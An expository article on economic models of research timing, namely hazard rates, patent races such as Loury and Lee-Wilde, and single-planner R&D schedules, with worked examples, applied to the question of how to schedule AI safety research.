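# Economic models of research races and innovation timing, applied to scheduling AI safety work

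## What is a hazard rate, and why do models of research timing use one?

Economic models of research timing describe how much to spend on research, and when, if nobody can predict when the research will succeed. Economists have built such models since the late 1960s, at first to study commercial invention and patents. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have since borrowed them to schedule safety research, which makes AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe, alongside capability research, which makes the systems more powerful.

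Safety researchers don't know when dangerous AI will arrive or how much work will make it safe. A firm trying to invent something faces similar uncertainty. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, notes that the invention may prove infeasible, development may take a long time, and a rival may succeed first. She treats the date of success as a random variable, which spending influences but does not determine. Most later models also represent the unknown date with a probability distribution, which money or effort shifts.

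In her model, unlike in the AI case, all the firms share a fixed last date, which she calls "the calendar date of Doomsday" and which can also represent the moment they give up. Someone planning safety research doesn't know when the deadline will come, so a model of the AI case has to treat the deadline as random too.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

The usual way to describe an uncertain date is by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Few people die at age 105, because few live that long, but the hazard of death at 105 is very high because it is measured only among people still alive at that age.

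The survival probability S(t) is the chance that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1. Over a short interval dt it loses a fraction h(t)dt of its current value, where h(t) is the hazard rate, so it falls at the rate h(t)S(t). This gives S(t) = e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up from the start to time t. The chance that the event has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−H).

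Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the rule to an AI catastrophe. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The rule can also convert a probability into a cumulative hazard. In one worked example, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over about 18 months at full speed. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4), or about 0.077 a month if the hazard were constant.

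Cumulative hazards are convenient because, unlike probabilities, they can be added. If the risk is 40 percent in each of two successive years, each year has a cumulative hazard of 0.51 and the two together have 1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 64 percent, not 80. Hazards from separate causes acting at the same time add in the same way.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the formula to existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Civilization has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. A hazard that stays at 0.1 percent a year lowers the survival probability to one half in about 693 years and toward zero in the long run.

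### The constant hazard and its missing memory

The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. The waiting time then follows the exponential distribution. Suppose that an event has a constant hazard of 10 percent a year:

| Years elapsed | Cumulative hazard | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 6.9 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 86% |
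| 30 | 3.00 | 95% |

With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, the mean wait is 1 divided by the hazard, or 10 years. The median is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the hazard, or about 6.9 years. The mean is longer because a few very long waits raise it. There is still a 5 percent chance that nothing has happened after 30 years. "We expect it in ten years" and "it is as likely as not within ten years" are therefore different forecasts. Under a constant hazard, the second implies a mean wait of more than 14 years.

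An exponential wait is memoryless. If the expected wait is 10 years and seven pass without the event, the expected remaining wait is still 10 years. Economists often model human lifetimes this way, though the assumption is plainly false. In Econ-ARK's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, a person who has lived a thousand years is no more likely to die next year than a newborn. *A Life-Cycle Overlapping-Generations Model of the Small Open Economy* (Heijdra and Romp, 2005) recounts that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz distinguished two causes of death as early as 1825. Pure chance gives a constant hazard, and deterioration makes the hazard rise with age.

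A research process is memoryless if its chance of success depends only on present effort and not on past work. In Reinganum's model, a firm accumulates knowledge z by spending on research, and the chance that it succeeds with z or less is 1 − e^(−λz), where λ is a constant. If the firm has not yet succeeded, its chance of success in the next instant is λ times the rate at which it is acquiring knowledge at that moment, regardless of how much it has already accumulated. A firm with ten years of failed attempts therefore has the same prospects as a newcomer that spends equally fast.

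Reinganum chose the exponential form partly for convenience and partly to make her results comparable with earlier papers, and she warns that one of her technical results would not hold under other distributions. The assumption seems doubtful for safety research, because researchers hope that current methods for testing and understanding AI systems will still help with future ones. Gan's model therefore includes a stock of safety knowledge that protects against the dangers of every later system.

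A hazard can also be constant but unknown, in which case the expected hazard falls as time passes without the event. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss an argument of this kind by Peter Sozou in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. A planner who gives equal odds to a hazard of 20 percent a year and a hazard of 2 percent starts with an expected hazard of 11 percent. The chance of ten years passing without the event is 82 percent under the low hazard and only 14 percent under the high one. If that happens, the planner should shift belief towards the low hazard, and the expected hazard drops to about 4.6 percent. The true hazard hasn't changed, but the planner has learned which of the two is more likely.

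### Why a hazard works like a discount rate

A discount rate is the rate at which a decision-maker marks down future value. At a discount rate ρ, a payoff V at time T is worth e^(−ρT)V today. If there is also a constant hazard rate h of losing the entire payoff before T, the payoff survives to T with probability e^(−hT). Its expected value today is then e^(−(ρ+h)T)V, so the hazard rate is simply added to the discount rate.

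Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with a blackbird that waits beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive at any time and eat all the berries. The bird should therefore discount the ripe berries at the hazard rate of the crows' arrival, even if it has no other reason to prefer food now to food later.

The result comes from Yaari (1965). *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* studies how people decide how much to spend and save without knowing when they will die. In Heijdra and Romp's version, a person weights satisfaction at a later date by e^(−(θt+M)), where θ is the person's rate of pure impatience, t is the delay and M is the cumulative hazard of dying before that date. If the hazard of death is constant, M is that hazard times t, so the person discounts at a total rate of θ plus the hazard. Yaari credited the idea to Irving Fisher,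 who had used sailors as the classic example in *The theory of interest*. Fisher called them "natural spendthrifts" because they always faced the risk of shipwreck.

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 100 dollars received in ten years is worth 74 dollars today. If there is also a 10 percent yearly hazard of losing everything, it is worth 27 dollars.

The shortcut works only under two conditions. First, the event must wipe out the whole payoff. If half of it would survive, adding the full hazard to the discount rate discounts the future too much. Second, the decision-maker must be unable to change the hazard. If spending on safety could cut it from 10 percent to 5, the same 100 dollars would count as 45 instead of 27. A fixed discount rate leaves out this gain from spending, which is the main thing one wants to know about safety research.

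Whether changing the pace of technology changes the danger depends on the source of the hazard. State risk accrues with time spent at a given level of technology, while step risk (sometimes called transition risk) accrues with each advance in technology, however fast it is made. The distinction appears to come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which gives an asteroid strike as the standard state risk and the arrival of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. Gan counts both for AI, since a system already in use can do harm in any month and training a stronger one is itself dangerous.

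### Stocks, choices and shadow prices

Once somebody can influence the hazard rate, the timing of research becomes an optimal control problem. In such a problem, a choice at each moment affects how a stock changes, and the aim is to maximize total value over the whole period. In Border's example in *Introduction to Capital Theory*, a firm with a stock of capital chooses its rate of investment to maximize the present value of its income. In a safety model, the stock is safety knowledge and the choice is how much money, labour or computing power to put into safety research.

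Today's choice changes tomorrow's stock, and with it every later choice. The planner can still consider each moment separately by using the stock's shadow price, which is the value, over the entire remaining future, of having one more unit now. No market quotes this price, so the planner has to work it out. *An Economic Interpretation of Optimal Control Theory* (Dorfman, 1969) explains the resulting rule in plain economic terms. The planner should adjust the choice until the immediate gain from a little more of it balances the effect on the stock, valued at the shadow price. For research, the immediate gain is negative because research costs money now, so the planner should keep buying knowledge until the last unit costs as much as its shadow price.

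The value of safety knowledge depends on the hazard rate of catastrophe. Suppose one more unit of knowledge prevents a million dollars of damage every year and never goes out of date. The planner discounts at 3 percent a year, and a catastrophe that would end everything has a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, which the extra unit does not change. The unit is then worth 1 million divided by 0.13, or about 7.7 million dollars. Without the hazard, it would be worth 1 million divided by 0.03, or about 33 million dollars.

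Each year, the value of the service the unit provides plus any rise in its shadow price must equal that price times the discount rate, which includes the hazard rate. Here the service is worth 1 million a year, which is about 13 percent of the 7.7 million price, so the price stays constant. If the unit also lowered the hazard of catastrophe, the value of that reduction would be added to the yearly service, and the price would be higher.

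Gan points out that no one has measured how much a given amount of real safety research lowers the hazard, so the shadow price of safety knowledge can be defined but not computed. Researchers can still use the models to work out how the best schedule would change if safety research were more or less productive.

The same method shows that Yaari's extra discounting does not always change what people do. In the Econ-ARK notes, a consumer faces a death hazard d, earns interest at a rate r and discounts the future at a rate θ out of impatience. The stock is wealth, and the choice is spending c, which gives the consumer satisfaction log c. One more dollar of spending adds 1/c to satisfaction, so the shadow price of wealth must equal 1/c. An insurance company pays the consumer an extra return of d on all wealth and, in exchange, keeps whatever is left at death. The effective discount rate is therefore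 θ + d, and the effective interest rate is r + d. The shadow price grows at the difference, θ − r, so spending grows at r − θ. The death hazard cancels, so spending grows at the rate an immortal person would choose.

This kind of insurance transfers wealth from those who die to those who survive. A catastrophe that kills everyone at once leaves nobody to receive the transfer, so the hazard of such an event stays in the discount rate of anyone planning for society as a whole.

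### Three families of models

Economists have combined these pieces in three main ways. The first is the patent race, in which rivals spend on research and the first to succeed takes the prize. Economists use these models to study how fast each rival will go when any of the others might finish first. Reinganum contrasts the early papers of this type with the work of Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz, who followed a single decision-maker choosing a path of spending over time. Their approach leads to the second family, in which an imagined planner decides for everyone concerned how research effort should rise or fall over the years when its completion date is uncertain. The third family, which includes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, covers entire economies. Economists use it to study how much consumption a society should give up for safety when the technology that makes it richer could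 also destroy it.

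## How fast do rivals go in a patent race?

Each firm in a patent race chooses how much to spend on research. Spending more shortens the expected time to success and improves the firm's chance of coming first, but its rivals are making the same calculation. Economists solve models of such races by finding a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm does the best it can given what the others do.

### Two ways to pay for research

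Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) set out the basic model. Research is memoryless, so a firm that spends x has a constant hazard h(x) of making the invention. Its rivals' hazards sum to a, the discount rate is r, and the prize is worth V on the day somebody wins it. (Loury treats the prize as a perpetual flow of income, but a lump sum makes the formulas easier to compare.) Firms succeed independently of one another, so their hazards add. The expected wait until somebody succeeds is 1/(a + h), and the firm comes first with probability h/(a + h).

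To value the firm's chance of the prize, take a short interval dt at time t. The race is still open with probability e^(−(a+h)t), the firm then succeeds with probability h dt, and discounting reduces the prize to Ve^(−rt). Adding this up over all future dates gives Vh/(a + h + r). Loury's firm pays x once, at the start, so its expected payoff is

Vh(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the payment rule. Their firm pays x per year until somebody wins, and then stops. (They also allow a fixed cost of entry, which is left out here.) The expected payoff becomes

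(Vh(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r).

In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that compares these models, Vickers (1985) suggests that the two kinds of spending might be laboratories and equipment, which are a sunk cost at the outset, and researchers' salaries, which continue until the race ends.

At the best level of spending, one more unit brings in exactly as much as it costs. Economists call this the first-order condition. Write h′(x) for the extra hazard that one more unit of spending buys, and π for the firm's expected payoff from the race. Under Lee and Wilde's rule the condition simplifies to

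h′(x)(V − π) = 1.

A firm that wins today receives V but gives up its place in a race worth π, so an immediate win improves its position by V − π. Under Loury's rule the condition is

Vh′(x)(a + r)/(a + h + r)² = 1.

### A worked example

Let h be the square root of x, so that doubling the hazard takes four times the spending. Let V = 1 and r = 0.05 per year. The extra hazard h′(x) is then 1/(2h), and Lee and Wilde's condition becomes h = (V − π)/2. With n identical firms, substituting the payoff for π gives a quadratic equation:

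(2n − 1)h² − (n − 1 − 2r)h − r = 0.

Two firms therefore solve 3h² − 0.9h − 0.05 = 0, which gives h = 0.348. Loury's condition becomes a + r = 2h(a + h + r)², which needs a numerical solution. The results are:

| Number of firms | Hazard per firm, Lee and Wilde | Expected years to invention | Hazard per firm, Loury | Expected years to invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 5.6 | 0.260 | 3.8 |
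| 2 | 0.348 | 1.4 | 0.353 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.8 | 0.329 | 1.0 |

Extra firms make the invention arrive sooner under both rules. When a third firm joins the race, the other two speed up under Lee and Wilde but slow down under Loury.

Lee and Wilde's result follows from the term V − π, the prize minus the value of still being in the race. The race is worth 0.64 to a lone firm, so it gains only 0.36 by winning immediately. Once a rival appears, the race is worth 0.30 to each firm. Each then gains 0.70 by winning immediately, so it is willing to spend more to win. A rival also shortens the race, but a firm stops spending when the race ends, so its expected costs fall too.

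In Loury's model, a firm buys its research capacity at the start and gets no refund if a rival succeeds early, when the capacity has been in use for only a short time. This discourages spending, while the threat of losing the prize encourages it. The discouraging effect is stronger whenever the firm's own hazard is below a + r. This is always true in a race among two or more identical firms, because the rivals' combined hazard, a, is at least as large as the firm's own. For a lone firm, a is zero, and in the example its hazard is well above r, so the arrival of a first competitor raises its hazard from 0.260 to 0.353 even under Loury's rule.

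Vickers warns against reading too much into the reversal, since x is a total in one model and a yearly rate in the other. He cites Reinganum's point that a firm in Lee and Wilde's model may spend less in total when it has more rivals, because the race ends sooner. In the example, each firm's yearly spending rises from 0.121 with two firms to 0.164 with three, but its expected total spending, before discounting, falls from 0.174 to 0.135. Vickers also combines the two kinds of cost in one model, with the simplifying assumption that each firm ignores its own effect on the total hazard. In that model, an extra rival could raise spending on both laboratories and researchers or lower both.

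### What a single owner would do

Suppose one owner runs both laboratories, pays both bills and collects the one prize. Under Lee and Wilde's payment rule, the owner maximizes 2(Vh − x)/(2h + r), which gives 4h² + 0.2h − 0.1 = 0 and a hazard of 0.135 in each laboratory. The expected time to the invention rises from 1.4 years with rivals to 3.7 years with one owner, and the combined value of the two laboratories rises from 0.61 to 0.73.

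The competing firms go faster than a single owner of both laboratories would because neither takes the other's loss into account. Each rival gains 0.70 from an immediate win, but part of that gain comes from taking away the other firm's chance of winning. A single owner would gain only 0.27, the difference between the prize and the value of carrying on. The owner would still keep both laboratories open, since one alone would be worth only 0.64. Each laboratory has diminishing returns, so two slow ones are cheaper than a single fast one. Loury's payment rule gives different numbers but leads to the same conclusion, with the owner choosing a hazard of about 0.168 in each laboratory and expecting to wait about three years.

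This owner considers only the firms' interests. If customers gain more from the invention than the winner can charge them, a planner for the whole society would want it sooner than the owner would, and the competitive pace might even be too slow. Loury leaves such gains aside when he concludes that a fixed number of rivals each spend too much. In this example, the only harm from haste is the added cost of research, but in the races that matter for AI safety, haste may endanger every competitor.

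Loury also concluded that too many firms enter. If research has increasing returns at small scale, firms keep entering until expected profits fall to zero, and each ends up smaller than the most efficient size, which is the size that yields the most hazard per unit of money. Lee and Wilde found that firms that pay as they go end up larger than the most efficient size. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 model, which Vickers presents alongside Loury's, assumes that each firm ignores its own effect on the industry's total hazard. With free entry, every firm then runs at the efficient size, but the market may have too many firms or too few.

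### Why a memoryless race has no schedule

In the example, neither firm has a reason to change its speed while the race continues. With two firms under Lee and Wilde's rule, each chooses a hazard of 0.348 on the first day. There is about a 25 percent chance that neither has succeeded after two years. If so, both firms still face the same prize, costs and rival, and the money already spent has no effect on their prospects, so the best hazard is still 0.348.

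Vickers makes the argument in general form. If nobody succeeds during a short first interval, the race that begins at the end of it is a copy of the original race. The equilibrium in the second interval should therefore be the same as in the first, and so on indefinitely. So best effort is constant when the hazard depends only on present effort and nothing else changes. Lee and Wilde's firms choose one rate for the whole race, but they would not want to change it if they could. (Loury's firms pay everything on the first day, so they have no later choice to make.)

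A model like this can justify front-loading safety research, or saving money for later, only with an added assumption, such as an end date, a prize or cost that changes over time, or results that remain useful after the work that produced them ends.

In the model Reinganum developed in papers of 1981 and 1982, each firm chooses a path of effort over time and can respond to what all the firms have learned so far. In equilibrium firms don't respond to this knowledge, because it is irrelevant when research is memoryless, and effort depends only on the date. Effort rises over time, which Vickers traces to two assumptions. The prize has the same present value whenever a firm wins it, so it grows relative to the discounted cost of pursuing it, and the race has a fixed last date. When Vickers discounted the prize like the costs and moved the last date further and further away, effort settled at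 the constant level that Lee and Wilde's model gives for the same costs.

In the worked example, a known end date alone raises the hazard each firm chooses, and nearly all of the increase comes in the last few years. Suppose two firms under Lee and Wilde's rule must both stop for good on that date. Each still chooses a hazard of 0.348 with ten years left, 0.354 with five years left, 0.42 with one year left, and 0.50 at the end. The hazard rises because the remaining race is worth less as the date approaches, so a firm gives up less by winning now.

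Reinganum also let losing firms copy the invention for a smaller reward. A larger reward for copying lowers effort at every point in the race before the last moment. An extra rival makes every firm work harder under perfect patent protection, but may make them all work less if copying is profitable. Even when the copier earns as much as the inventor, firms in her model keep working, because if a firm waited, its rivals might all fail before the last date and leave nothing to copy.

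Hunt (2001), in *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*, models an endless sequence of memoryless races. Each firm sets its research intensity at the start of a race and keeps it constant until somebody makes a discovery, so having a sequence of races doesn't by itself make firms vary their research intensity within each race.

### When a small lead ends the contest

Vickers remarks that memoryless models aren't really models of races, because past efforts matter in a race. One firm can be ahead of another only if the model includes some form of lasting progress, and then it matters whether rivals can see that progress.

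*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with an extreme case in which a firm's hazard depends only on its experience, the total time it has spent on research, and rises with it. Firms can't gain experience faster by spending more. They can only continue at a fixed cost per year or leave for good. Two firms compete, and one starts slightly earlier. The race would be profitable for one firm alone, but if both stayed until the end, both would expect to lose money.

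In the only credible equilibrium, the later firm drops out at once, however small the other's head start. If both firms continued, the earlier one would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a determined rival, and the later firm would then have to leave. Both can foresee this, so the later firm leaves at the beginning and saves its money. Fudenberg and colleagues call this result ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

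Discovery is still random in this model, and the later firm would have nearly as good a chance of winning if it stayed. But when the race can't be profitable for both firms, the follower stays only if it has some prospect of becoming the favourite. If the race were profitable for both, neither would have a reason to leave, and the head start would not decide who wins.

Fudenberg and colleagues then gave the follower two ways to get ahead. In one, firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final invention, and the less experienced firm may get lucky and make it first. Depending on the costs and the chances of success, the follower may drop out at the start, stay for a limited time, or keep going until the leader completes the first stage.

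The other way is secrecy. In their third model, each firm advances zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's move only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm without competition would take one step at a time. A follower that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one step per period. When the firms are level and near enough to the end, both take two steps. When the follower is one step behind, it chooses at random between dropping out and trying to catch up, and the leader chooses at random between one step and two.

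Suppose two firms race for a prize of 20, and each can take one step at a cost of 1 or two at a cost of 3. The leader has three steps to go and the follower four. In equilibrium, the follower drops out with probability 8/9 and takes two steps with probability 1/9. The leader takes one step with probability 3/7 and two with probability 4/7. Taking two steps draws the follower level only if the leader takes one. Being level is then worth 7 to each firm, so the follower's expected gain is 3/7 of 7, or 3. This equals the cost of two steps, so the follower is indifferent between taking them and dropping out. A larger prize makes both firms work harder on average and lengthens the part of the race in which a follower will still compete. If the delay before firms see each other's moves shrinks towards zero, the follower always drops out, and the firms compete only while they are exactly level.

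*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players who take turns paying for progress towards a finishing line, with no luck involved. A player's effective lead depends on its distance from the line, how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it turns money into progress. A player that values the prize enough can therefore make its rival give up even when the rival is nearer the line. Rivalry affects the winner's behaviour in the first stage at most, and after that the winner proceeds as if it were alone.

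Harris and Vickers also considered a race in which one player wants only to stop the other from winning, as a firm with a monopoly might want to keep a newcomer out. Vickers reports that this aim gives the defender a strategic advantage, which can lead the challenger to give up even when the challenger is closer to finishing, more efficient and more eager for the prize.

### Effort by stages left

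With no luck at all, contests end too abruptly to be realistic. Vickers's thesis contains a model in which luck and visible progress both matter. Two firms each have to complete several stages of research. Within a stage, progress is memoryless and a firm's hazard of finishing the stage equals its effort. Running at a hazard h costs h²/2 per unit of time, and nobody discounts the future. The first to complete all the stages wins a prize worth 1. Vickers computed the effort each firm makes in equilibrium, which depends on how many stages it and its rival have left:

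| Firm's own stages left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

Effort peaks when both firms have one stage left. If the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader's effort is 0.378 and the follower's is 0.250. The leader then has a probability of 0.378/0.628, or about 60 percent, of completing its stage first and winning the race. If the follower completes a stage first, the two are level and each has an even chance, so the leader's overall probability of winning is about 80 percent. If the follower has three stages left instead of two, the same calculation gives about 94 percent.

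The leader slows down as its lead grows, from a speed of 0.667 when the firms are level to 0.170 when it is two stages ahead. The model has no discounting, so the leader's only reason to hurry is its rival. A leader that valued finishing sooner would slow down less. The follower slows down even more as it falls behind, because it gains less and less from completing one more stage. It never gives up entirely, since effort costs almost nothing at very low speeds. Against a rival with three stages left, a firm works harder with two stages left than with one, so here being close to the rival matters more than being close to the finish.

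In a simpler variant, which Vickers compares to a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. A firm that leads by one stage has a 2/3 chance of advancing next. The chance rises to 4/5 with a two-stage lead and 8/9 with a three-stage lead, so leads tend to grow. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) likewise finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both make more effort as the gap narrows, although in its race with two separate measures of progress this holds only under certain conditions. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reaches much the same result for a two-stage race, in which both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

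Dividing the race into stages also restores a limited kind of schedule. A firm keeps its effort constant until it or a rival completes a stage, then adjusts to its new position. It can plan in advance how hard to work in each position, but it cannot know the dates on which it will speed up or slow down.

### When the follower works harder

A follower in a stage race has little reason to hurry, because a completed stage gets it only part of the way to a finish that the leader may reach first. Past work done within an unfinished stage counts for nothing. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let all past work count. His firm has a stock of knowledge z, adds to it at a rate u, and may lose some of it each year through forgetting or staff turnover. Its hazard is

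h = λu + γz^ψ,

where λ measures how much present effort contributes, γ measures how much past effort contributes, and ψ determines whether additional knowledge has falling, constant or rising returns. If γ is zero, the race is memoryless again. One of his illustrations is a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures. Its chance of a discovery this week depends on the cultures it started in earlier weeks, and new ones will only matter later.

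The firm now has two reasons to spend. Let W be the value of its place in the race and P the prize for coming first. Each extra unit of effort adds to the chance of winning immediately, which is worth λ(P − W), as in Lee and Wilde's condition. It also adds to the stock of knowledge, each unit of which is worth the shadow price that a planner would use. The firm raises its effort until the marginal cost equals the sum of these two benefits.

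Doraszelski solved the game numerically, since it has no exact solution in general. He found that a firm tends to cut back its research as its own stock of knowledge grows, because its past work already gives it a good chance of winning. The follower has less knowledge to rely on and eventually works harder than the leader, though it may do less early in the race if knowledge has rising returns. When a rival gains knowledge, a firm with a large stock works harder, while a firm with a small stock eases off. In his simulations, these reactions matter less than the effect of a firm's own stock. Total spending need not peak when the firms are level, unlike in the stage races.

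He cites the race to sequence the human genome as one that a stage model would not capture. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up sharply. Celera started behind but completed a draft in 2000. One episode can't establish which model is right, and economists have since tested race models on firms and on volunteers in laboratories.

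Whether the follower gives up therefore depends largely on what past work does for the leader. If past work puts the leader so close to finishing that the follower can't win, and the race is too costly for both to continue, the follower should drop out. Hidden progress or a lucky breakthrough gives the follower a reason to stay. If past work instead raises the leader's chance of success so much that further effort adds little, the leader can ease off, and the follower has reason to keep working hard for longer.

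## How should one planner time research whose completion date is uncertain?

Even without rivals, a planner has a reason to hurry, because a reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. But fast research usually costs more per unit of progress. Economists who studied this trade-off in the 1970s and 1980s mostly concluded that effort should rise as a project nears completion. How far that conclusion holds depends on what the planner knows about the difficulty of the work.

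### A project of known size

The simplest case has no uncertainty. A project needs a known amount of progress, L, and the planner receives a prize W on completing it. Spending c per year produces progress at a speed of √c, so doubling the speed takes four times the annual spending. The planner discounts at a rate r and never loses progress.

When spending c a year produces progress at a speed of √c, one more unit of progress costs 2√c. Only total progress matters, so if a unit cost less in some year, after discounting, the planner could save money by moving work to that year. On the best schedule, the discounted cost of another unit is therefore the same in every year. This means the undiscounted cost, 2√c, grows at the discount rate, r. Speed then also grows at r, and spending, which is the square of speed, grows at 2r. With a discount rate of 5 percent, spending grows at 10 percent a year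 and doubles about every 7 years.

The planner must also choose when to finish. Finishing a day sooner earns a day's interest on the prize and saves a day's spending, but the planner has to fit that day's progress into the time that remains. At an annual rate, the gain is rW + c and the cost is 2c, because the planner must make up √c units of progress at 2√c each. The two are equal when the rate of spending at the end is rW. Working backwards from there gives the project's value at the start, (√W − L√r)².

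Suppose the prize is 100 million dollars, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the project needs 20 units of progress, where spending 1 million a year produces one unit a year. The planner starts by spending 1.5 million a year, ends at 5 million and finishes after 11.9 years. The project is worth 30.6 million at the outset. This rising schedule costs 34.7 million in total, compared with 33.7 million for spending the same amount every year and finishing on the same date. But the rising schedule has a lower present cost, 24.7 million compared with 25.5 million. The saving is about 3 percent, so a planner who prefers a level budget loses little by using one.

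*Optimal Management of a Research and Development Project* (Lucas, 1971) compares four versions of the planner's problem. The completion time is either known or random with a known distribution, and the yearly cost is either fixed or variable, in which case spending more brings completion forward. In *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (1985 working paper, published 1986), Grossman and Shapiro credit Lucas with the rule behind rising expenditure. They liken it to Hotelling's rule for exhaustible resources, under which the price of a resource such as oil rises at the rate of interest.

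They also worked out how the schedule responds to changes in the project. A larger prize raises spending throughout, while a longer project lowers it at every stage except the very end. A higher discount rate lowers spending at the start and raises it at the finish. Without discounting, spending would be constant, at whatever rate gives the most progress per dollar. Nor does a planner gain from pausing a project worth doing, since an idle period only delays everything. (Yoram Barzel's work on launch dates, in which waiting can pay, rests on different assumptions.)

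An outside threat to the prize works much like a higher discount rate. Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz's 1972 model describes a firm that knows what it would cost to finish by any given date but doesn't know whether a rival will finish first. The rival appears only as a hazard and doesn't react to the firm. In the example, a rival with a hazard of 5 percent a year raises the effective discount rate to 10 percent. The planner then starts by spending less, 1.35 million a year, but ends at 10 million a year and finishes after 10 years if the rival hasn't won by then. The project's value falls to 13.5 million. If the rival's hazard is 20 percent a year or more, the project isn't worth starting.

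*Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) combines this threat with uncertainty about the work itself. The threat can deter a firm from starting a project, but under the paper's assumptions it never makes a firm abandon one it has begun. Kamien and Schwartz also compare a threatened firm with an unthreatened one at equal levels of accumulated effort. If their spending paths cross, the threatened firm spends less early on and more later, as in the example. Kamien and Schwartz couldn't establish whether the paths must cross.

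### When nobody knows how much work is left

Grossman and Shapiro suspect that the case where a project's size is known fits ordinary investment better than research, where nobody knows in advance how much progress will be enough. Kamien and Schwartz (1971) assumed that the planner knows only a probability distribution over the total effort required. The key quantity is then the completion rate, which is the chance that the next unit of effort brings success, given that all earlier effort has failed. It is a hazard rate per unit of effort instead of time.

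The completion rate rises in any search through a limited set of places. If a document is equally likely to be in any of ten cabinets, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it is in the first. If the first is empty, there is a 1 in 9 chance that it is in the second, and if the first nine are empty, it must be in the last. Kamien and Schwartz showed that if the completion rate never falls, planned spending rises until the project succeeds or time runs out. They warned that spending might not rise if researchers became more pessimistic as they worked.

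Their 1971 model had a fixed last date. Grossman and Shapiro removed it and found that, in both cases, the planner should spend more on the project the more it is currently worth. When speed is the square root of spending, yearly spending exactly equals the discount rate times the project's expected value at that moment. In the earlier example, the planner starts by spending 5 percent of 30.6 million, or 1.5 million a year, and ends by spending 5 percent of the full prize, or 5 million a year.

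If the completion rate rises over time, the expected wait for success shortens as the project continues, so the project's value and the spending on it both rise. If the rate is constant, both stay constant, as in the memoryless race. If the rate is going to fall, the planner may cut back before the fall starts, because the project's value already reflects the poorer prospects ahead.

Bad news can also arrive all at once. Keep the prize of 100 million and the discount rate of 5 percent, but suppose the solution is equally likely to lie 10 or 20 units away. The planner finds out which on reaching 10 units:

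| Point in the project | Expected value (millions) | Yearly spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 45.1 | 2.3 |
| Just before the test at 10 units | 80.1 | 4.0 |
| Just after the test fails | 60.3 | 3.0 |
| Just before completion at 20 units | 100 | 5.0 |

Spending rises as the test approaches, drops by a quarter if the test fails, and then rises again. Grossman and Shapiro call the drop a "disappointment effect".

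The uncertain project is worth slightly more than one that needs 15 units for sure, which would be worth 44.2 million. An early success raises the value by more than an equally large delay lowers it. Grossman and Shapiro prove that some uncertainty about difficulty is always better than none if the average difficulty is the same. But further uncertainty can make a project worse by delaying the discovery that it's hopeless. Suppose nobody discounts and each unit of progress costs 1 million. One project has an even chance of success at 10 units and is otherwise hopeless. Another has a 1 in 4 chance of immediate success, a 1 in 4 chance of success at 20 units, and is otherwise hopeless. Both succeed half the time, but the first costs 10 million on average and the second 15 million, because the planner must complete 20 units to learn that the second is hopeless.

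Luck may also affect how fast the work goes. Grossman and Shapiro consider a series of tasks in which progress on each is memoryless. If the lone firm from the Lee and Wilde example, with its prize of 1, must complete three equally difficult tasks instead of one, its best hazard is 0.095 a year on the first task, 0.136 on the second and 0.179 on the third. Effort rises from one task to the next because the prize is closer and discounting reduces it less.

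Other assumptions about the prize or knowledge can change the pattern. In *Optimal expenditure patterns for risky R&D projects with time-dependent returns*, Messica and David let the prize depend on the completion date. With a constant completion rate, they found that spending roughly follows the expected return over time, so it can fall if delay makes the prize less valuable. In *Optimal Investment in Research and Development Under Uncertainty*, Cerqueti, Marazzina and Ventura report that spending should fall over time as a share of the value of the firm's accumulated knowledge. In their simulations, the amount of money spent rises as knowledge grows even though the share falls, so their result departs less from the pattern than it seems to.

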